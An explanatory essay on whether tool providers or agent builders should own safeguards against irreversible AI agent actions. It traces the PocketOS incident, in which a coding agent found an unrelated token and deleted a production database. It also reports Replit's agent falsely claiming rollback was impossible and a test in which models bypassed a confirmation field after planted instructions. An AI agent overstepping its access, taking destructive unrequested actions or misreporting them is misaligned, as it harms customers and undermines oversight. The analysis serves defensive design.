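# Whether tool providers or agent builders should own safeguards against irreversible agent actions

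## The parties, and the path from a model's decision to a changed record

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that carries out the actions the model proposes. Agents edit files, run commands, delete databases, send messages and spend money, often on systems run by other organisations, such as cloud hosts, email providers, shops and banks. Some of these actions are mistakes that cannot be undone. There is disagreement over whether preventing them should fall to the organisation that runs the system, the one that built the agent, the one that trained the model, or the customer who connected them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, concluded that under current designs responsibility cannot be clearly attributed or enforced.

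When a chatbot gives a wrong answer, the user can spot the error and discard the answer, and nothing else has changed. When the same model has tools, its error changes the state of a system, which *Designing for Doubt* (2026) treats as a different kind of failure and not just a worse one. The harm may still be small if someone notices the change and can reverse it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* gives the example of an agent that deletes a production server with no snapshot, where the loss may be final. Whether the server can be restored depends on what somebody did before the mistake. The parties therefore need to agree who is responsible for safeguards before an irreversible action happens, whereas they can repair a reversible one first and settle responsibility afterwards.

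### The parties

The *service* is the system an agent acts on, and the *tool provider* is the organisation that runs it or publishes the interface agents use to reach it. The *model developer* trains the model. The *agent builder* makes the product that people use, including the *harness*, which is the software that takes the model's proposed actions, passes them to tools, and can allow, block or ask about each one. The *customer* is the person or firm that holds the account on the service and connects an agent to it. Some customers also install an *intermediary*, which is a gateway or proxy that inspects requests between the harness and the service.

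The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar chain. It lists "tooling providers" separately from model developers, platform providers, app developers, deployers and end users, and notes that one organisation may fill several of these roles. Anthropic both trains the Claude models and builds Claude Code, a coding agent. The cloud host Railway both runs a service and offers its own agent in its dashboard. A duty on "the agent builder" therefore applies to a role that quite different companies can hold.

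### One delete request, step by step

Suppose a small firm runs its application on a cloud host, and an employee tells a coding agent to clear out the storage volume left over from last month's test. (A volume is a disk in the host's data centre; a database is typically stored on one.) The instruction names a goal but includes no volume identifier or list of permitted operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between what the user intends and what any system can enforce, and the model fills the gap by inference.

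The harness sends the model the conversation and a description of each available tool that gives its name, purpose and arguments. The model replies with structured text, in this case the name of a delete operation and the identifier of a volume. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own"; the application extracts the arguments, performs the operation and returns the result. The model receives the tool's description and results but never its implementation. Unless the description, an earlier result or its training includes the information, the model can't take into account whether this delete is immediate or can be reversed within two days.

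The harness comes next, and it can check an action after the model proposes it and before it takes effect. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, use the term "execution boundary" for the line between the model deciding to do something and the thing happening. Every step up to this point falls before that line and is harmless. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, separate two questions that a check here can address. The first is whether the action follows the rules, for example whether deletion is a permitted operation and the volume is in a permitted project. Code can answer that with a yes or a no. The second is whether the action does what the user wanted. They argue that this can only be estimated, whether before or after the action, because nobody can observe the user's intent directly. That is too strong for flagrant cases after the action,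 since a firm that has lost its live database can be fairly confident it did not want that. But for a delete, the check that matters comes before the action, and there their claim holds.

For some tools, the application's harness has no chance to intervene before a call runs. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, and the application usually learns of a call only after it has finished. The model developer does the harness's job for those calls.

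If the firm has an intermediary, the request passes through it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions as they run, describes a gateway that agents connect to in place of the tool servers. The gateway receives each request and response and can accumulate a history of the session, but it lacks the user's original request and the model's reasoning unless the harness passes them along. It also can't stop a call that takes another route, so the network must be configured to send all traffic through it. Context is limited partly by design. The Model Context Protocol is an open standard through which agent applications connect to tools, and its *Architecture* (2026) specifies that the full conversation stays with the application and each tool server receives only the context it needs.

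The service now receives a credential, the name of an operation and the identifier of a volume. It authenticates the caller by establishing whose credential this is, then authorises the request by deciding whether the credential permits this operation on this resource. Neither step uses the employee's sentence about last month's test. Surapani and colleagues point out that possession of a plain API key is enough for access, and the service can't distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. Tokens issued under OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, carry a *scope*, the set of operations and resources the token covers. Ordinary scopes are coarse, though. One that permits sending email doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

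This step is short in Railway's interface. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the caller authenticates and calls an operation, and the operation runs. Deployment scripts have long relied on this behaviour, and the interface treats an agent's request the same way as a script's. Railway issues tokens for a single project, a workspace or a whole account. An account token authorises the deletion of any volume in any project the account can reach, whether the volume was made for an old test or holds the live database.

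Whether the data can then be recovered depends on how the provider built deletion. A *hard delete* erases it at once, while a *soft delete* marks it as deleted but keeps it recoverable for a set period. Until spring 2026, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard recoverable for 48 hours, but immediately erased those deleted through its programming interface. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated 1 May, announced the 48-hour period for both, after an agent had deleted the production database of PocketOS, a software firm that was a Railway customer. Backups are a separate safeguard, but they offer less protection if the same request can reach them too.

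| Stage | Information it has | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The purpose, and usually which data matters; the exact call only if the harness displays it | To connect the agent, to grant a broad credential, to approve a call |
| Model | The conversation, tool descriptions, results of earlier calls | To propose the call |
| Harness | The conversation, the exact call and its arguments, often the credential | Any call that passes through it |
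| Intermediary | The call, the response, the session so far; the purpose only if the harness sends it | Any call routed through it |
| Service: authentication and authorisation | The credential and its scope, the operation, the current state of the resource | Any call, whoever makes it |
| Service: stored data | The contents, older versions, backups | Immediate erasure, by delaying it |

Parties further down the table know less about the purpose of an action, but their refusals are harder to evade. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the location of enforcement determines which operations are visible to the check and which effects it can block. Suppose the model has picked the live volume by mistake. The harness has the conversation, which contains the word "test", while the service has records showing that an application is currently reading and writing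 the volume. The mistake would be obvious to anyone with both facts, but ordinarily neither the harness nor the service has both unless the agent happened to look the volume up first.

### Degrees of irreversibility

An action is irreversible when nobody can undo its effect with the means available afterwards and an acceptable amount of effort or expense. Irreversibility is a matter of degree because these conditions are too. *POLAR* (2026), which proposes a method for screening agents' tool calls, describes how research has moved from a yes-or-no criterion for irreversibility to a graded one.

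*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) offers the most usable scale of reversibility so far. It sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a further action can reach an acceptable equivalent at a bounded and knowable cost. It is hard to recover if recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. An action is exactly restorable only if a full record of the prior state exists, the party concerned can write that state back without another person's intervention, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

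A deleted volume with a backup may satisfy all three, or nearly. If the customer can restore it from a dashboard, they lose only what the application wrote after the last backup. If only the provider's staff can reach the backup, the same deletion moves up to "hard to recover", because the customer depends on the staff's willingness and working hours. Timing matters too, since a 48-hour recovery window that opens on Friday evening closes before anyone is back at work on Monday.

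Restoring a saved copy can also erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a text file, had a second writer change a different paragraph, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A merge that compared the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. Restoring a database from last night's backup causes the same problem on a larger scale, because it erases every order and sign-up made since then.

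Deleting a volume that has no backup is fully irreversible once any soft-delete period has ended. The request can be identical to the one in the previous case. The only difference is what somebody arranged beforehand, so a provider or a customer can prevent this kind of irreversibility.

An email that its recipient has read is irreversible for another reason. Deleting the stored message doesn't erase what the recipient learned, and a backup wouldn't help. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that takes a snapshot before every destructive action. The snapshots cover the local environment, but they may not make it possible to undo sent emails or calls to third-party services, so the design calls for human approval before those actions. Soft delete and backups can restore a volume after a mistake, but a safeguard for email is useful only if it acts before delivery.

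Payments and contracts fall between reversible and irreversible actions, because reversing them depends on other people. They can also make it expensive to refuse later demands. Bhatia and Neuman imagine an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat. The letting agency's agent then demands biometric identification and the user's full bank history. A security monitor correctly halts the process, and the user forfeits the deposit.

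Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can call and labelled 333 of them as having no effect. Of the 203 that do change something, they put 115, or 57 percent, in the irreversible class at the top of the scale. These are draft judgements about what the tools could do, not how often agents do it. When one of the two authors reviewed a sample with AI assistance, the new ratings matched the draft for 75 of 148 tools and were higher for 67. Much of the disagreement concerned assumptions that can't be checked from a tool's name, such as who is able to perform the recovery. Agents also misjudge whether an action can be reversed. Vanlightly recounts how Replit's coding agent deleted the production database of a user, Jason Lemkin, and told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back.

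### Where the duty could fall

Those who favour making the tool provider responsible can cite *Revisable by Design* (2026), which argues that actions can be made easier to undo only by changing the tools, not by improving the model or prompt. They can also cite *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which argues that a server's security cannot depend on the user's trust in the agent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects the agent builder's product, the "coordinating wrapper" around the model, to protect the user from harm and repair any damage, but it leaves the user with final responsibility for having used the chain at all. Those who would start with the model developer can cite *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts who gave developers of general-purpose AI the highest responsibility for addressing AI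 risks in general. The blog post *AI didn't delete your database, you did* holds the customer responsible, arguing that people can't blame a tool for their own mistakes, and IMDA likewise holds that organisations deploying agents remain accountable for what the agents do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that manage cloud infrastructure, puts safeguards in several places, applying the same constraints at a gateway, which has more context, and at the server, which an agent cannot bypass.

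## One deleted database, traced through every layer

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On the afternoon of 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the Railway volume that held its production database. The agent was built into Cursor, Anysphere's code editor, and was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model developer, agent builder, tool provider and customer were separate organisations, and each controlled at least one safeguard that might have prevented the loss.

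Most of the detail comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It searched for an API token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send Railway a request to delete a volume. Crane says this took nine seconds. The deletion also removed the volume's backups. On Saturday morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and PocketOS was reconstructing three months of reservations from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

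Railway doesn't dispute the main facts. Abdelwahab reproduces the same request and agrees that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Some reports get the date wrong. A news article reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The database's own entry gives 24 April.

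### Why nothing stopped the request

PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, and Cursor supplies its own rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each request. When Crane asked the agent to explain its actions, it quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user explicitly requests them, then listed the instructions it had broken. This reply, which Crane calls a confession, is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that doesn't match the process behind its action.

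The quoted rule is more informative. It covers commands in git, a version-control tool, not requests to a cloud host. A sensible reader would extend the rule to database volumes, but the model had to make that inference itself, and no software checked the result. The agent also wrote in its reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, an explicit ban on touching production might not have helped either. Anthropic controlled the model's training, Cursor the system prompt, and PocketOS the project rules.

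Cursor's harness was the next place to stop the call. Crane quotes Cursor documentation describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop commands or tool calls from altering production. It is unclear why they didn't stop this one. The agent sent its request with curl, a general-purpose program for making web requests, so a filter that looked only for file-deletion commands would have missed it. Cursor's protection for external files also has a known gap. It limits editing and writing tools but not terminal commands, according to a Cursor reply in *Critical incident*, a forum thread about a deleted Documents folder.

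Cursor users can let terminal commands run automatically or require approval for them. Crane doesn't say in his post which setting he used, which is the largest gap in his account. If automatic running was on, PocketOS had given up a check that Cursor offered. If it was off, either somebody approved the command or the check failed.

PocketOS was responsible for protecting the token, which it had created to add and remove custom domains and had left on a developer's machine. In his first post, Crane blamed Railway for not warning how much the token could do. He later conceded, in a reply quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, that keeping a production key on a computer had been PocketOS's mistake. Information Age reported that he answered critics who thought he had given the agent too much access by saying that the agent had found the access. That distinction affects how much to blame PocketOS,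 but Railway's server accepted the token from anyone who presented it.

Railway then deleted the volume immediately, because its API still lacked the dashboard's 48-hour delay. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, called the API operation a "legacy endpoint" in a statement quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). That description is a little generous, because the request went to version 2 of Railway's GraphQL interface, at an address that differs only in domain name from the one Railway's *Public API* gives developers today.

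Railway also had safer routes for agents. Its MCP server uses a browser login, short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, and the customer chooses which projects to expose. Abdelwahab claims that an agent using it can't "go rogue", but the PocketOS agent didn't use it. That agent had a token and a terminal, which were enough to call the ordinary API.

### Where the founder's account and Railway's conflict

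Crane and Abdelwahab are each partly right about the token. Crane claimed that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root". Abdelwahab replied that the right scope had existed and that PocketOS's token happened to be the broadest kind.

Railway did offer narrower tokens, called project tokens, which each work in only one environment of one project. Customers were using them about two years before the incident, but they were hard to discover. Railway's older guide, *Use the Public API*, lists only team and personal tokens. In *API key with restricted scope?*, a customer named pascal struggled to get a project token working, and Railway said to use an account token if it didn't work. Pascal eventually worked out that project tokens needed a different request header, which the documentation had omitted, and submitted a correction.

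Crane was right about operations. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens restrict where the holder can act, but none is described as restricting the kind of action. Railway's OAuth route lets a user grant permissions by role and by selected project, but it is meant for third-party applications. PocketOS needed a token that could only manage domains, and Railway's published list doesn't include one. A project token might not have saved the database either. Custom domains usually belong to production services, so the token for this job would probably have been a production token. The deletion might still have failed, since pascal found that project tokens reject some queries, but Railway's guide doesn't make clear whether deletion is one of them.

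The dispute over backups is similar. Crane complained that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, so that one deletion removed both. Abdelwahab answered that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" off-site for every customer, and that the API call had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. But Railway's *Backups* still includes the warning Crane cited, that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Railway's guide for Postgres databases says more bluntly that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, for which customers need a separate export.

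A customer, tlonny, had already worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping production while clearing test volumes. Another user suggested a template for copying backups off-site. PocketOS evidently had no recent off-site copy, because the best backup it could find on its own was three months old.

### Recovery, and what changed afterwards

Crane contacted Cooper on X within ten minutes of discovering the loss. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible. He and Cooper made contact on Sunday, and Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. It is unclear from the public statements whether Railway used the off-site copy or the hidden customer backups. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion turned out to be hard to recover rather than irreversible, because PocketOS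 could get its data back, but only with help from Railway's staff.

Other customers can't count on the same help. In May, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume, and asked whether Railway had any infrastructure-level copy. The reply was that a deleted volume could be restored for 48 hours, but that there was "no path forward" if the customer had wiped it, and it didn't offer the disaster backups. Crane's post, by contrast, had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the following Thursday.

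Railway extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions, delayed the deletion of attached backups, and promised to make token scopes clearer. By 15 May it had added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which lets customers restore a database to a chosen earlier moment. After the incident, Cooper also promoted a product called Guardrails, but its two policies at the time covered only public domains and network proxies, not deletion.

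Crane had made five demands:

- confirmation of destructive operations that an agent cannot complete by itself
- tokens limited by operation, environment and resource
- backups kept outside the volume they protect
- published commitments on recovery
- enforcement that doesn't depend on a system prompt

Crane's first four demands are mainly for tool providers. The last criticises agent companies, but he wanted enforcement in API gateways, token systems and the code that handles deletions, which is close to the old security rule of never trusting the client. Railway let API deletion requests go through and made the results reversible, rather than adopting his first demand. This suits deployment scripts that rely on deletion without a person present.

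Cursor and Anthropic said much less. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) had found no statement from either company when it reported the recovery. Leib's article credits Cursor with new guardrails, but the ones it describes were Railway's. Cursor's closest later response was to a different loss, described in *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026). A customer reported that on 13 May an agent that had been asked only to "sync" ran a badly quoted deletion command from the root of a Windows server's drive and removed about 250 gigabytes. Cursor replied that its engineers were working on better guardrails for terminal commands, and asked whether the agent had been set to run commands automatically. Anthropic appears to have made no public statement about PocketOS.

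Users have also accused Railway's own agent of deleting data, though the evidence is weak. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), posted in late May, shows screenshots of an agent apparently replacing a crashed database's volume. Railway's automated support replied that both changes were marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect. If that is correct, staging held the destructive changes for review, as Abdelwahab had described, and the user mistook a proposal for a completed action. The user never confirmed this. A second report, *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent* (johanstivenrengifo), seems to predate the PocketOS incident. It says a disk holding about 400 megabytes of production backups was lost, but nobody from Railway answered in the thread, and the user marked it solved without explanation.

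### Which single change would have been enough

Railway recovered PocketOS's data, so the harm to prevent was two days of disruption and a real risk of losing three months of records. The table shows one change at a time, with everything else as it was on 24 April.

| Change | Who controlled it | Effect on 24 April | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour delay on API deletions, including backups | Railway | PocketOS restores the volume itself after a short outage | A wiped volume; records deleted inside the database |
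| Recent backup outside Railway | PocketOS | PocketOS loses only the data added since that backup | Some downtime, whatever caused the deletion |
| Token limited to managing domains | Railway to offer, PocketOS to choose | Railway refuses the call | A call made with a broader token |
| No token on the developer's machine | PocketOS | The agent lacks this credential | A call made with any other credential it finds |
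| Approval for every terminal command | Cursor to offer, PocketOS to keep on | A person can stop the call | A command approved without a careful reading |
| Confirmation through a separate channel | Railway | The call waits for a person | Any destructive operation the rule omits |
| Model asks before deleting | Anthropic, through training | The agent never sends the call | The next case in which the model fails to ask |

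Either the delay or the outside backup would have preserved the data even if every earlier safeguard had still failed. Both work regardless of which agent is used, where the token came from or why the model used it. The outside backup covers more kinds of accident, including a wiped volume and a failure at Railway, but PocketOS would have had to set it up and keep it current. The delay would have protected a customer who had done nothing, as long as someone noticed the deletion within two days. Crane noticed almost immediately. Railway already had the mechanism and needed only days to extend it.

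Removing the token would have blocked only the route the agent took. A domain-only token would also have blocked only that route, unless PocketOS had also kept every broader credential away from the agent.

The value of human approval depends on what the person sees. Here, the person would have seen a curl command containing a long volume identifier, with nothing to show that the volume held production data. A developer expecting a staging task might still have stopped at the word "delete". Crane suggests making the user type the volume's name, but an agent that can write an API request can also put a name in it. Having to look up the name might have revealed the mistake, but a text message to a person would be a firmer check.

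### How typical the case is

Nobody has a reliable rate for losses of this kind. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue compiled largely from news reports, files PocketOS as incident 1469. It is the only incident on the database's *Cursor* page with Cursor listed as the developer, although Cursor's own forum contains at least the two other reports of destructive deletions described above. A count from the database would therefore partly measure which losses the press covered.

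The largest collection comes from Cyera, a data security company. For *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) started with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to filter and group them, reviewed the results by hand, and arrived at 344 cases relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. The most common type of damage they list is deletion or destruction of code, with 65 incidents, most of which they attribute to coding agents running without confirmation steps.

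These figures show that PocketOS was not an isolated case, but they don't establish much more. The main categories add up to 218 incidents, not 188, and the report doesn't explain the difference. Deletions make up 30 to 35 percent, depending on which total is used. The sources include unverified user complaints, and there is no count of agent actions that went well. Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a steep rise from December, but they link the rise to the spread of coding agents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that individual agents became more dangerous. Their summary of PocketOS, dated 28 May, still describes some data as permanently lost, a month after Railway had restored it. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (Cyera, 2026) promotes Agent Guardian, a product aimed at this kind of risk.

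PocketOS may be a poor model for other cases in one respect, because its agent deleted data by sending a request to another company, which could have refused or delayed it. Many reported deletions involve files on the user's own machine, where no tool provider receives a request. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in little more than 100 seconds. According to *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026), the user had told it to change only a test copy, but a Windows directory junction, which links one folder to another, led it to the real project. An API delay like Railway's would not have helped there, so protection depends on the harness, the operating system and the user's backups.

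Even so, a storage provider can sometimes help. Cross also describes how, on 4 November, Claude was asked to renumber pages and deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Baude got the files back because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

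## Enforcement by the service, and the rule never to trust the client

Crane wanted enforcement that doesn't depend on a system prompt, and one of the oldest rules in computer security, "never trust the client," supports him. It means that a server should check for itself anything it relies on, because the people who run the client (the program that sends the requests) can change or replace it. An agent's harness is a client, so the rule partly supports giving the tool provider the duty to prevent a mistaken deletion. It puts the check where no caller can skip it, but security engineers developed it for callers who try to get something they aren't allowed to have. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database had a valid token, and the token allowed the deletion.

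### Where the rule comes from

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) examined how the US Air Force could let people with different security clearances share one computer. Anderson's panel assumed that a legitimate user might be hostile and could write and run any program. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt to reach data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough to analyse and test completely. The US government's catalogue of security controls still sets these three conditions (CSF Tools, *AC-25*). A check in an agent's harness fails the first two from the service's point of view, because the customer can turn it off and other programs can send requests without it.

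*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which underlie the rule never to trust the client. *Complete mediation* requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, which requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. *Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses a request unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice, because a user soon complains if the designers forget to permit something legitimate, whereas a system that permits requests by default appears to work even when they forget to forbid something harmful.

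### A price the buyer can edit

Early web shops trusted prices sent by the client. According to O'Reilly's *Parameter manipulation vulnerabilities*, programmers put an item's price in a hidden field of the web page, and buyers changed it and ordered at a huge discount.

Suppose an online shop sells a jacket for 100 dollars. The page contains the item number and the price, and the buyer's browser sends both back with the order. If the buyer changes the price to 1 and the server charges the price it receives, the buyer gets the jacket for a dollar. The shop could add a script to the page that rejects altered prices, but the buyer can delete the script or send the order without opening the page. To prevent this, the server has to ignore the price in the order and use the one in the shop's own list.

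A training exercise, PortSwigger's *Lab*, has a subtler version. The server checks that a customer has enough store credit before selling them a jacket, but it takes the jacket's price from the customer's request, where the customer can change it.

MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, covers any server that relies on the client to protect it. MITRE advises developers to repeat every client-side check on the server. It still considers the client's checks useful because they can give users quick feedback and help reveal attacks. If the server receives input that the genuine client would have rejected, that suggests somebody bypassed the client. Developers still make the mistake of trusting the client. In September 2026, GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a vulnerability listing, added a WordPress plugin that failed to validate the total price of a paid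 registration.

### The same argument applied to agents

Most of this also applies when the client is a harness instead of a browser. The harness runs on the customer's computer or the agent builder's servers, where the tool provider can't inspect it. The customer can turn off its approval prompts. An agent with a terminal can call the service directly, as the PocketOS agent did with curl. A provider also serves many harnesses, and if it relies on all of them to require approval before a deletion, a customer who connects even one with weak safeguards is at risk.

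Some server authors rely on the client to ask for confirmation anyway. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of servers that offer tools to agents through MCP. One of them, for the mapping program QGIS, skips its own confirmation by default on the grounds that clients handle it. This is almost a textbook case of CWE-602. Yao and colleagues counted a tool as destructive if it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimated that 90 percent of such tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation (95 percent confidence interval, 82 to 95 percent). The server also can't detect whether the harness asked anyone to confirm.

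A cloud host can't check a deletion the way the shop could check a price. The shop could reject an altered price because it had its own record of the right one, but a cloud host has no record of which volumes a customer wants to delete. It has a list of permissions, and PocketOS's token had permission for the deletion. Railway's server checked that the request was authorized, which satisfied complete mediation, and even a perfect reference monitor would have allowed the deletion.

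Saltzer and Schroeder's definition of an unauthorised change covers any change contrary to the wishes of the person who controls the information, so it includes the PocketOS deletion. Their mechanisms are narrower, since they compare requests with recorded permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder also exclude features "usable only for mistake prevention" from what they call protection. Anderson complained that commercial systems in 1972 had controls only for accidents and errors, because their designers hadn't expected deliberate attacks. Railway's API had nearly the opposite weakness in April 2026, because it could turn away strangers but did nothing to slow down a customer's mistake.

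One of the eight principles, *least privilege*, does apply to mistakes. It says that every program and user should have only the permissions the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder say its main purpose is to limit the damage from "an accident or error."

### The confused deputy

A program can also have valid permissions and still do damage that nobody authorised. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives an example from Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its Fortran compiler permission to write files in a system directory called SYSX so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the file in SYSX that held the company's billing information. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed the write, and the debugging output replaced the billing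 information.

Hardy explains why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users had legitimate access to files there. It couldn't keep a list of sensitive files either, because somebody would have to update the list whenever a new one appeared. The underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own authority for the statistics and the user's for the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority to apply to each. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, then found that some applications needed more than two.

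Hardy's preferred remedy was a *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

People now apply the term "confused deputy" to agents, though not always in Hardy's sense. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines it strictly, as a deputy that exercises a privilege because of a request from a user who lacks that privilege. In the example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee who is not allowed to open the salary database asks an agent with access to open it for them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for an agent that misuses its legitimate authority because an attacker manipulated it with planted text.

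The PocketOS incident fits neither definition. The firm was entitled to delete its own volume, and no attacker was involved. If Railway had checked whom the agent was acting for, it would have found PocketOS and allowed the deletion.

In both cases, somebody granted authority for one purpose and a program used it for another. PocketOS created its token to manage domains, and nothing in the delete request tied the token to that job. Hardy's remedy would solve part of this. In the earlier example of storage left over from a test, the employee could give the agent a capability for that one volume. If the agent then guessed the wrong identifier, it would do no harm, because it would have no authority over the live volume. But the employee would have to find the right volume first, which may be most of the work they wanted the agent to do.

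### What a service can enforce without knowing the purpose

A service can enforce several protections without information about the user's purpose, using only the credential, the request, its own records and its control over when an operation takes effect.

To enforce a narrow token scope, the server checks the requested operation against the credential and refuses any operation or resource that the scope doesn't list. Old tokens therefore won't permit destructive operations that the provider adds later. The scope fails if the agent can find a broader token, or if the harm lies in the details of a permitted operation. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to Stripe's payment service. Developers can restrict the toolkit's key and its list of actions, but the model still supplies the amount,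 the currency and the customer. Stripe's own servers may apply further checks, but a scope that permits refunds doesn't by itself prevent a refund of the wrong amount. Narrow scopes also suit a script that does the same job every night better than a coding agent, whose owner may not know in advance what access it will need.

Deletion protection is a setting on an individual resource. While it is on, the server refuses to delete the resource, whatever credential the caller presents. Turning it off takes a separate request. Amazon and Google both offer it for cloud databases. But the same token can often turn off the protection and delete the resource. An agent that receives an error about deletion protection may do exactly that, and some developers want it to, because otherwise a clean-up they requested stops halfway. The provider can require a different permission for turning the protection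 off, which would follow another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, *separation of privilege*. Under this principle, different people or programs hold two keys, so that no single accident is enough to defeat the protection. Deletion protection still covers only the resources that somebody remembered to mark, unless the provider turns it on for every new one.

Soft delete, such as Railway's 48-hour delay, needs the least information because the server treats every deletion the same way. It fails if nobody notices the loss in time, or if the caller can also order immediate erasure. It also fails when the deletion happens inside the resource. If an agent deletes every row of a table, the host that stores the database's volume receives only ordinary disk writes, so no recovery period begins.

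To limit bulk changes, the server counts the records a credential has deleted in the past hour, or the money it has sent, and refuses or holds further requests above a threshold. This could interrupt an agent that was deleting thousands of emails in a loop. It wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through a single request about a single volume. Customers will also ask for higher limits when they have legitimate reasons to make thousands of changes at once, such as moving to a new system. An agent may also stay under every limit by spreading its requests over several services. Surapani and colleagues name limits on such accumulated actions as one of the main gaps in agent authorisation.

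Limits of this kind address a problem that permissions alone can't. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a permission check can't prevent a leak to a permitted recipient whom outsiders can observe if the check ignores both the content and the quantity of data. A quantity limit reduces how much can leak, but it does little if the one sensitive fact fits in a short message.

Preconditions depend on the current state of the resource. A server can refuse to delete a storage bucket that still contains files, or a volume that a running application is using. It can also require the caller to send the version number of the record it last read, and refuse the request if the record has changed since. In the storage example, a precondition would have the best chance of catching the mistake before it took effect, because the live volume is in use.

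Preconditions don't stop an agent that removes the obstacle, for example by emptying a bucket and retrying the deletion. A check for recent use would also miss archives and backups, which are rarely used. Comparing versions catches an agent that is acting on outdated information but not one that has chosen the wrong target, since it can look up the live volume's version as easily as the test volume's.

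### Scripts that depend on immediate obedience

Crane's first demand was for a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself. The common objection is that an API is meant for programs, so nobody is at a keyboard to type "DELETE", and a developer who wants a person to confirm should ask that person before calling the API. Abdelwahab also pointed out that deployment scripts rely on immediate execution. If a provider starts holding requests until somebody answers, a script that has run unattended for years may stop.

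The objection is right about the easiest form of confirmation, an extra request field such as "confirm=true". Yao and colleagues built a test server that required this field before it would delete a note. When the user had asked for the deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash filled in the field on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without checking with the user. They also planted instructions to delete a second note in the list of notes. Even when the planted text didn't mention the field, other models, all low-cost, completed 127 of 169 attempted deletions by filling it in themselves. The field has the same flaw as the hidden price, because the server relies on a fact that the client supplies. Yao and colleagues estimate that about 9 percent of destructive tools in the registry have a confirmation the model can satisfy, and only about 0.5 percent won't run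 until a person has answered.

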